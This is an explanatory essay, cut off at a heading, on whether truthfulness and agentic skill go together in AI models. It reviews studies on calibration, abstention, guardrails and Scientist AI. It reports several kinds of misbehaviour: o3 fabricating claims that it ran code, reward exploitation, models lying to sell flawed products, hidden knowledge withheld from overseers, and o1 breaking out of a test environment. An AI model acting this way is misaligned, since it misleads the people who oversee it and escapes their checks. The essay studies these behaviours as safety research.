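OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-4.5 compared it with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. o3-mini answered only 15% of the questions on SimpleQA correctly, against 62.5% for GPT-4.5, but it fixed more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified (61%). GPT-4.5 did better on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of freelance programming jobs, completing 32.6% against 10.8% for o3-mini. Broad knowledge may help more with varied jobs than with well-specified bugs, but this is only a guess because the two models differed in so many ways.

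The later reasoning models became better agents while making more false claims. Compared with o1, o3 fixed far more bugs but gave wrong answers to twice as many of the questions about people. OpenAI attributed this in its system card to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. o3 did attempt more of the questions, 92% against 63% for o1. Its accuracy was 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher, so wrong answers made up most of the increase in answers. The smaller o4-mini was less accurate than o1 and wrong more often, but it was almost as good as o3 at fixing bugs.

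Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code, although it had no access to tools. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside the chat. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with further fabrications. OpenAI's reasoning models made such false claims more often than its other models. Transluce suggested that training might have rewarded correct final answers without penalising false accounts of how the model had reached them. It also noted that the models had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have had to guess what they had done.

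A false claim to have run a test matters more than a wrong date of birth, because someone supervising an agent may rely on that claim when deciding whether to check the work. o3 became a better agent anyway, so developers can't assume that training for agentic skill will make a model's reports more reliable. The comparison also counts against the strongest version of the idea that the same training improves both truthfulness and agentic skill, although training on other tasks or with other rewards might still improve both.

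### What a correlation can show

Even a strong correlation between truthfulness and agentic skill would be hard to interpret. Suppose again that general capability has a correlation of 0.81 with TruthfulQA scores and 0.8 with agentic skill. If general capability were the only link between truthfulness and agentic skill, and the relationships were roughly linear, the two would still have a correlation of about 0.65 (0.81 × 0.8). Correcting a model's false beliefs would then not improve its agentic skill. Only a correlation well above 0.65 would suggest some further connection.

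Comparing models of equal general capability would remove this effect, but it could also hide the effect that the hypothesis predicts. Measures of general capability usually include tests of knowledge, and truer beliefs might make a model a better agent by improving its general capability. A researcher who found no remaining correlation would not know whether truthfulness had no effect or worked entirely through general capability.

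Truthfulness and agent ability can also correlate simply because both improved over time. The best score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026, while agents became able to finish much longer tasks. Anything else that improved steadily over those months, such as the quality of AI-generated video, would correlate with both. Having the same developer can also produce a misleading correlation, because models from one company share data and training methods. Ten models from three companies therefore provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones would.

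Accuracy, like general capability, rises with model size and training. Calibration, honesty and hallucination rates improve only weakly or inconsistently, or get worse, and some of the best agents have had high hallucination rates. This is roughly what we would expect if general capability were the main common cause of accuracy and agentic skill. It also makes it unlikely that agentic skill depends heavily on admitting ignorance on question-answering tests.

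Results from a quiz about the wider world are weaker evidence against the claim that true beliefs about the task itself make an agent more capable, because the quiz doesn't test those beliefs. To find out whether they affect how much an agent gets done, researchers have to change what a model believes about its task without changing the rest of the model.

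## What happens to agentic skill when truthfulness is changed on purpose?

Training rarely changes only a model's beliefs. It can also change how readily the model guesses, how it uses tools and how long it reasons before acting, so the available experiments are imperfect tests of the hypothesis. But most of them compare a model with a retrained or differently instructed version of itself, which removes many of the differences that make separate models hard to compare.

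### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because the usual ways of training and testing them reward guessing. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The problem starts in pretraining. A system that could produce only valid statements could also sort valid statements from invalid ones, so producing them is at least as hard as sorting them. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from two corrections that are usually small, a pretrained model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would missort statements from an even mix of valid ones and errors. Sorting is hardest when facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, so a model can't work out a birthday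 it hasn't memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

A model could still avoid hallucination by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text badly, which pretraining penalizes. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance when it should. Kalai and colleagues think this often fails because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points more on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Guessing still raises a model's expected score when it searches and finds nothing useful.

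Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers in the main benchmarks and state the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can work out how sure it needs to be before answering, as in the quiz.

One of the nine benchmarks, SWE-bench, tests agents. Suppose an agent is certain to fix 60 of 100 bugs and has a 10% chance of fixing each of the others. If it submits a patch for every bug, it will fix 64 on average. If it says it probably can't fix the other 40 and submits nothing for them, it will score only 60 but spare its users about 36 bad patches. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task therefore counts honest abstention as a loss of skill. If an agent's score falls after it is made more truthful, researchers have to check whether it got worse at the work or just stopped guessing.

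### Rewarding calibration and abstention

If Kalai and colleagues are right, changing the reward should change how often a model guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning to train it to state its confidence along with each answer, with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best to report q = p, which earns p² on average. An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49, and one that is 30% likely earns 0.09. The model therefore gains by choosing the likeliest answer and also by reporting its doubts accurately.

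The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several passages. Damani and colleagues removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six tests that the model hadn't trained on.

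| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly, but accuracy barely changed. The same thing happened when the researchers trained the model on maths problems, where the two rewards gave accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7%. On tests outside maths, the calibrated version of that model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (50.9% versus 52.5%). So better calibration alone had no consistent effect on accuracy.

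The model's confidence figures did help when Damani and colleagues used them to combine several answers to the same question. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers beat a simple majority vote. The agent tidying the server had the same advantage when it could tell its reliable beliefs from its unreliable ones.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded abstention directly. They used the scoring of the AA-Omniscience index, in which a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores zero. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with documents retrieved for each question. The model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, fell from about 85% to 45%.

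Training made the model more accurate, but giving credit for abstention reduced the gain. The same training without that credit raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, and left wrong answers at 39.5%. With credit for abstention but no retrieved documents, average accuracy over four tests fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, while wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. All of that improvement in truthfulness came from withholding answers, as with Model B in the quiz.

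Wei and colleagues also tested whether the training had damaged the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy went from 83.0% to 84.6%. The result was far worse with a cruder method, fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" to every training question it had failed in all 256 attempts. That model abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems and solved only 2.4%, although it could solve most of them before the fine-tuning. A developer who measured only false statements would have counted this as a success, because wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%.

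Rewarding abstention can also stall learning. The kind of reinforcement learning that Wei and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If the model abstains every time, all the attempts score 0 and none is better than the rest, so the model gets no training signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of such collapses as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal, and notes that several earlier projects had run into similar problems in practice.

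The main experiments in both studies covered question answering and maths, in which a model's only action is to answer. They show that a developer can make a model much more truthful with little effect on its reasoning, but not how this affects its skill as an agent.

### Search agents that state their confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) came closer by training three small Qwen models to answer questions with a search tool. They compared three rewards: one for correct answers alone, Damani and colleagues' reward, and one of their own. The table shows accuracy, with calibration error in brackets, on SimpleQA Verified, a checked subset of SimpleQA that the models hadn't trained on.

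| Model | Correctness only | Damani and colleagues' reward | Xuan and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% (0.61) | 21.2% (0.03) | 36.6% (0.19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% (0.44) | 24.4% (0.05) | 40.9% (0.15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% (0.29) | 33.1% (0.04) | 41.8% (0.11) |

The reward that had worked well for plain question answering made the search agents much better calibrated but much less accurate. Xuan and colleagues think the models learned to exploit this reward. It gives 0 for a wrong answer stated with zero confidence, and an average of only 0.01 for an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success. On a hard question, an agent can therefore give up, say it has no confidence in its answer, and lose almost nothing. The replacement reward gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, so the same attempt earns at least 0.1 on average.

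With the new reward, accuracy rose in six of the nine combinations of model and test, by up to 8 percentage points, and fell by less than 1 point in the other three. When the agents switched to a commercial web search service, their accuracy was within 1 point of that of the agents trained on correctness alone. So an agent can become considerably better calibrated without getting worse at its task, but it doesn't reliably get better at it. It is also hard to attribute the gains to calibration, because the new scheme gives more reward for correct answers too.

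Xuan and colleagues also looked at how tools affect confidence before any calibration training. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 15.5% correctly without tools and 43.1% after reinforcement learning with search. But on the questions it got wrong with or without search, its average confidence in its answers rose from 88% to 95%. On competition mathematics problems, similar training with a code interpreter raised accuracy from 12.2% to 18.2% and lowered confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87%.

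The proposed explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats getting any results as support for its answer. This complicates the idea that training with tools improves truthfulness and agentic skill together. Training with search made answers more truthful overall, as it had for WebGPT, but it also made the remaining false answers sound more certain. All three models were small and the tasks had short, checkable answers, so larger agents may behave differently on longer tasks.

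### Acting on doubt

These search agents reported their confidence at the end, when it could no longer affect their work. Doubt can improve a plan only if the agent uses it earlier, to decide whether to check something or ask someone.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask the user a question only when it expects the answer to make it less uncertain about what the user wants and to improve its next tool call. This is close to Good's theorem, in which information has value only if it might change the agent's choice.

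*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) adds that an agent must look for missing information in the right place. In one example, a travel agent correctly asks a passenger about a preference, but also asks for a ticket number that it could have found with its own tools. The proposed agent asks the user if it is unsure what they want, checks with a tool if the goal is clear but it is unsure of the facts, and otherwise acts.

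The distinction matters for the claim that better beliefs let agents work longer without supervision. A more knowledgeable agent needs fewer checks, and one that is good at checking needs less help with facts. But an agent can't work out from knowledge about flights whether a particular passenger would rather leave early or change planes. Some interruptions come from gaps like this in the instructions, and an agent that stopped asking about them would be more autonomous but no more competent.

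Current agents are not good at knowing when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong to act in the other. In one pair, for example, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved version of a policy document, but in one of the two tasks the file and the official registry disagree about which year's version is approved. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and deciding at random whether to act can't score above 25% on average.

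Of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs. Thirteen models passed fewer than half. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument if developers train agents mainly on tests that reward completion. Small differences between the models mean little, because each model attempted each task only once and the models ran in four different kinds of agent software. Agents can also be overconfident about whether they will eventually succeed at an entire task, according to work by Kaddour and colleagues cited in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026).

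Some agents recognised the problem only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, an agent would cancel first, discover that no suitable seat existed, and then tell the user. Its report was true, but the passenger no longer had a flight. A benchmark that scored only the agent's statements would not have detected the failure. The agent needed a true belief about the next flight before it cancelled the first.

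An agent can sometimes get such a belief by simulating an action. Some web agents, for instance, predict what a page will look like after a click and use the prediction to decide whether to click. Comparing such an agent with one that clicks without simulating first would not isolate the effect of truer beliefs, because the simulation also gives the agent more time to reason and lets it compare several plans. A better experiment would keep the simulation and vary only its accuracy. If an agent with a poor simulator did just as well, the benefit would have come from the extra planning.

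### Training better agents and measuring truthfulness

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse: how improving an agent affects its truthfulness. They used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better at tasks that require tools, and had it reason in writing before each action.

The researchers measured truthfulness by writing requests that the model could meet only with a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a certain town, and then withholding that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each test had 296 requests. A truthful agent would say that it couldn't do the task. A second language model counted a response as a hallucination if the agent invented a tool or used the irrelevant one. The rates below are the share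 of all responses counted as hallucinations.

| Version of the model | Task reward | Hallucinations, no tools | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to use tools without reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100% |

Training roughly doubled the model's task reward, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model made up tools from about a third to nine in ten. The model's score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so its improvement as an agent extended beyond its training tasks.

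The researchers considered several explanations for the rise in hallucinations. Hallucinations also rose when they trained the model only on school maths problems, which involve no tools, so learning that every request calls for a tool is unlikely to be the full explanation. The model's scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than 3 points, which is evidence against a general decline in that ability. After the maths training, the model's internal activations had changed little on maths problems and much more on requests for tools. This suggests that the training had side effects on tool use, which it neither rewarded nor penalised.

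Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase in hallucination, because the model trained without it hallucinated only a little more than before. But the model that reasoned also learned much more. Its reward rose by 0.23, about four times as much as the other model's, and its hallucination rate with no tools rose by 55 percentage points, about eight times as much. More successful learning could explain at least part of the difference in hallucination.

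A model whose reasoning users can switch on and off is a better control, because its training stays the same. With an irrelevant tool available, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. Qwen3-32B's rate rose less, from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tools available, both models stayed below 9% with reasoning on or off. Reasoning therefore seems to increase this kind of falsehood, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and the dramatic figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model with one training recipe.

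The study is still strong evidence against the idea that training for agentic skill always makes a model more truthful. The comparison between o1 and o3 also suggested this, but those models differed in many ways. Here the researchers compared the same model before and after training.

They then tried to undo this effect. When the trained model had no tools, telling it not to use tools it didn't have lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Next, they trained it on pairs of responses, favouring an honest admission over an invented result when the necessary tool was missing, and tool use over an evasive refusal when the tool was available. This lowered the hallucination rate to 55.8% with no tools and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

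This is one of the few experiments in which researchers made an agent more truthful and then measured its skill at using tools, which fell by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues write that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from one method in one model. The agent may have become so cautious that it declined tasks it could have done, or the additional training may have made it lose some of what it had learned before. Training another copy of the model for the same amount on unrelated preferences would help distinguish these explanations. The final model was still a better agent than the original, scoring 0.34 against 0.22, but it also hallucinated more.

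The honesty training changed what the model did when a tool was missing, but it did not correct any false belief about how the tools worked. An experiment on admitting that a tool is missing is therefore only an indirect test of the hypothesis that truer beliefs improve plans.

Truthfulness training can also have side effects outside agentic work. Mahmoud and colleagues reported in 2025 that some interventions that made models more truthful also made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

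### When the truth gets in the way of the goal

An agent that knows the truth may still do better by hiding it. In *AI-LIEDAR*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave six language models goals that conflicted with telling the truth, such as selling a product with a flaw the model knew about. Each model talked over several turns with a customer, played by GPT-4o, who tried to find out about the flaw. GPT-4o also judged how truthful the models had been, and agreed with the majority of human judges about 85% of the time.

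Every model was fully truthful in less than half of its conversations, and most of the failures were evasions or omissions. GPT-4o told the full truth 41% of the time and a falsehood 6% of the time, while Llama 3 70B told the full truth 7% of the time and a falsehood 30% of the time. Su and colleagues call a model truthful when it passes on what it has been told, which is closer to honesty, and they count withholding relevant facts against it. All six models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, and the changes within a single model are more informative.

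When the researchers removed the stated reason for lying from scenarios about material gain, GPT-4o was truthful 70% of the time, up from 37.5%. When they instead told it that honesty was the top priority, it also became much more truthful, but its success at the goal fell by about 15% in relative terms. The fall was smaller in scenarios about protecting a reputation or sparing someone's feelings, where success is harder to define.

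This loss isn't evidence that truer beliefs lead to worse plans, because the instruction didn't change what GPT-4o believed about the product. An honest agent can't use plans that depend on lying, so it gives up whatever the lies would have gained. The seller may count that as a loss of capability, though the customer probably won't.

Lying more didn't make a model more successful overall. Llama 3 70B was far less truthful than GPT-4o but reached its goals slightly less often (70.9% against 75.2%). An agent can sometimes reach its goal without lying. In one scenario, GPT-4o had to persuade a tenant who disliked noise to renew a lease during noisy building renovations. It told the tenant about the work and offered a discount and more flexible terms, and the tenant renewed.

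## Can a system be highly truthful without being an agent?

The models in Su and colleagues' scenarios had goals that lying could help them achieve, such as selling a flawed product. A system with no goals would gain nothing by lying. If developers could build one that knew a great deal and only answered questions, they could pursue truthfulness without building agents. The danger would then come from how people used the system rather than from its true beliefs.

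### Oracles and tools

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An oracle with goals could pursue them through its answers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen lists problems that Bostrom raised in a 2014 book. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. People could also misuse an oracle that did neither.

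Even an oracle with no goals can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a trusted oracle publishes a forecast below 50%, but a higher forecast would make depositors panic and raise that chance to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the related idea of a tool AI in 2011. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays it, whereas an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but is not designed to trick the driver into taking it. On this view, agency is a separate step that programmers can leave out.

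### How Scientist AI would work

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The inference machine is a neural network that estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories according to their weights.

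Averaging over explanations matters most when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose that, based on a server's logs, there is a 70% chance that last night's backup worked and a 30% chance that it failed, and that deleting a folder does harm only if the backup failed. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would put the risk of harm at zero, while Scientist AI should put it at 30%.

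The system also has to separate facts from claims. A language model that learns to continue human text learns what people would write, including their lies and mistakes, and may pick up the goals behind their writing. Scientist AI would instead learn from records such as "this author wrote X", and treat the truth of X as one possible reason the author wrote it. A user could then ask how likely X is to be true, rather than how likely someone is to say it.

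### Why it might have no goals

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but its only output would be probabilities, and they give several reasons to expect that it wouldn't develop goals:

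- Training fits the system to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after it answers.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the initial weights of the theories, so the system can't choose between equally good answers for their effects.
- The system carries no memory from one question to the next, so it can't keep track of a plan.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and each extra bit of description halves its initial weight. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

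The bank example complicates the claim that there is one correct answer, because two different forecasts would both prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes the forecast's influence on the depositors. The penalty for longer theories has a different weakness, which is that it applies only to the theories the system considers, while a goal could also arise inside the neural network that does the calculations.

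Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this second problem. Real training never reaches the ideal answers, so they ask how often it would produce an imperfect predictor that is also dangerous. Their main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. They then derive a bound:

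Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we group predictors, before training, so that those in each group are about equally far from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of any group that would be dangerous, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

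They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

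But R depends mostly on whether the errors are independent. A predictor that had learned one wrong rule, such as "flattery is always harmless", might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had learned that rule, R could be about 1%.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The argument depends mostly on those conditions, because the bound follows in a few lines once C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it.

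### A truthful guard for agents

Bengio and colleagues don't expect everyone to stop building agents, so they also want Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action violates any plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. With a 1% limit, it would stop the agent on the server from deleting the folder, however large the agent's expected gain. The guardrail needs accurate beliefs about the effects of actions, but no goals beyond the rule people have written.

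Checking each action separately may not be enough. Suppose the guardrail allows actions that each raise the odds of a disaster by 1%. After 1,000 such actions, if the effects multiply, the odds would be about 21,000 times higher, and a one-in-a-million risk would become a risk of about 2%. The 2026 paper treats safety over a whole deployment as a further condition that developers would have to establish.

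The guardrail also has to understand the agent's plans. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Scientist AI's safety therefore can't depend on limiting its intelligence.

### What LawZero has built

The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that Bengio had become confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, but he attributed his confidence to a new line of work rather than a particular finding. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on narrow problems with short theories, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

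The one experiment described on LawZero's research page tested existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, not Scientist AI. When researchers disturbed a model's internal activations on one sentence, the model could identify which sentence they had targeted, often with perfect accuracy. This raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The short-term plan in the 2025 paper was to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. Testing that kind of guardrail could show whether it is useful, but not whether LawZero's new training method prevents a system from developing goals.

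### Turning a predictor into an agent

Suppose LawZero succeeds and builds a truthful predictor with no goals and no memory. Someone with a goal G could still turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. Write down the goal G and a history h of everything observed so far.
2. List the actions that are available now.
3. For each action a, ask the predictor how likely G is if the program takes that action, and call the answer Q(G | h, do(a)).
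4. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
5. Add the action and its result to h, then return to step 2.

The program supplies what the predictor lacks. The question contains the goal, the history serves as memory, and step 4 lets the system act. Without steps 4 and 5, the system would be Karnofsky's tool. The predictor can answer every question truthfully while the whole system pursues G, even if G is a crime.

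Step 2 is harder than it looks, because choosing among 10 actions 20 times in a row gives 10²⁰ possible sequences. Like the chess beginner, a program can know the effects of every move and still not find the good ones. But the program can also use the predictor to suggest actions, since a system that predicts skilled people well can also predict many of their plans. Bengio and colleagues describe a version in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then does it.

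A more accurate predictor makes this kind of agent more capable, because the program picks the best action more often. On long tasks, even a small drop in the error rate per step can make success much more likely.

Separation can therefore keep goals out of a predictor, but the predictor's knowledge can still be useful to an agent. This seriously limits the claim that the risk lies only in design choices, because even though the design determines whether the knowledge serves a goal, the accuracy of the knowledge affects how well it does so.

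Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build such agents, and the guarantees in the 2026 paper cover only dangers that arise within the predictor. They respond that any agency should sit in separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail before step 4. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a neural network, because an inspector can read the goal in step 1. But anyone with a full copy of the system could delete the guardrail, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures and regulation.

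*Tools want to become agents* raises a related worry about systems that only give advice. If a user asks a capable tool for the best plan that their resources allow, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The user can refuse, provided that the plan is clear about this.

### Would people leave a tool as a tool?

Gwern expects tools to lose out to agents, partly because waiting for people slows tools down. If a person's review takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the AI gets faster, removing the person becomes more tempting. An AI that needs one second per step and then waits 60 seconds for approval would work 61 times as fast without the wait.

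People may also come to add little to an AI's decisions. When people first played chess contests with computer help, they improved on the computer's choices. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opposing team's human player. A person who approves an AI's plans without being able to judge them provides little protection, even if the AI is officially only a tool.

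Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow the change. OpenAI's browsing models fit his prediction, since the company went from WebGPT, which could only read pages, to an agent that can buy things. But the pressure to build agents is less of a problem if Scientist AI is used as a guardrail than if it replaces agents, because a guardrail lets companies keep their agents.

Gwern also argues that agents will know more than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it can also act when that would teach it something. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

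Choosing each test after seeing the earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a software project has 1,000 versions, a bug appeared in one of them, and every later version contains it. Someone who tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, will find the first faulty version within 10 tests. Someone who must choose all the tests in advance needs 999 to be certain. Finding out what causes what can also require intervention. If doctors give a drug mainly to healthier patients, they may not be able to tell from records of who recovered whether the drug works, but they can find out by running an experiment.

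Bengio and colleagues reply that choosing an experiment doesn't require an agent. Scientist AI could estimate which experiment would most reduce its uncertainty, and people could carry it out and add the result to the data. In the search for the bug, it could choose all 10 tests this way. This takes more time, which brings back the economic pressure. An AI that chooses experiments to gain information might favour ones that tamper with the source of the information, so Bengio and colleagues would not let it consider such experiments.

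Much of Gwern's evidence is also about "actions" inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an input to process or which examples to learn from. These choices can make a predictor more accurate without giving it any preference about the outside world. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, as GPT-4.5 did. Gwern shows that a predictor benefits from choosing what to compute and observe, but not that it needs goals.

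*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the example is a warning about rewarding a model for results. Scientist AI's design rules out such rewards when the results are effects on the world.

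### When a system knows more than it says

All of this assumes that training can produce a predictor whose answers reflect the information it has. Suppose people train a model to answer 1,000 questions about a server's backups. The model has access to the whole disk, but the people see only a dashboard. The dashboard sometimes shows a damaged backup as fine, so they mark the wrong answer as correct on 30 questions.

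A model that reported what was on the disk would match 970 of their 1,000 answers. Training would instead favour a model that reported what a person looking at the dashboard would believe, because it would match all 1,000. If the people found and removed the 30 questions they had answered wrongly, both models would get a perfect score on the rest, so training would not favour the truthful one.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. The model may internally represent the damage to a backup, because this helps it predict other things, and still output that the backup is fine. More human feedback of the same kind might not help, since people would keep making the same mistake.

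A high truthfulness score is therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness than it seems. Tests use questions whose answers people already know, so a model that reports what people believe can score as well as one that reports the truth. The two models differ on questions that people get wrong or can't check, which is where a very capable system would be most useful. MASK might miss this difference too, because it treats a model's answer under neutral questioning as its belief. A model that always reported what people believe could give the same answer under pressure and appear honest.

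Such a model might also be a better agent than its statements suggest. If it planned using its internal picture of the disk, it could avoid relying on the damaged backups while telling people that the backups were fine. As a guardrail, it would perform worst on actions that looked safe to people but weren't, because it would report them as safe.

Scientist AI partly addresses this problem by separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true". In the 2026 design, the system can also generate statements that explain a prediction and estimate how likely each statement is to be true. Training penalises it when these probabilities are inconsistent, which should make it harder to give a convincing explanation that doesn't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the network may hold knowledge that it can't put into words.

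Labelling a variable "X is true" doesn't guarantee that it tracks the truth, either. The dashboard display may explain people's statements about backups better than the state of the disk does. Direct measurements, such as records of attempts to restore backups, would favour a model that tracks the disk, because a damaged backup will fail to restore whatever the dashboard shows. But people would first have to think of running that test.

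### The premise in dispute

Bengio and Gwern could agree that true beliefs don't create goals by themselves, and that people can add a goal from outside. The main dispute is whether a system that learns only by prediction, with people running its experiments, can keep up with agents that learn by acting.

If a system can be highly truthful without being an agent, a guardrail could understand the agents it watches, and companies would give up less by using a tool instead of an agent. If it can't, the guardrail will fall further behind as agents improve, even if it never develops a goal or tells a lie. Researchers could test this directly by giving a Scientist AI and an agent the same computing budget, then comparing how accurately each predicts the harm from actions that neither has seen before. LawZero would first have to build a Scientist AI large enough for this comparison.

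## Which catastrophic risks rise, and which fall, as agents hold fewer false beliefs?

Accurate beliefs about what an agent's actions will do are necessary for a guardrail, and also for anyone who wants to use the agent to cause harm. But correcting false beliefs makes a dangerous task much easier only if those beliefs were the main obstacle. The chess beginner already knows all the rules and still loses, so learning them more accurately would not help. For each risk, it therefore helps to ask what has limited it so far.

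### Cyberattacks

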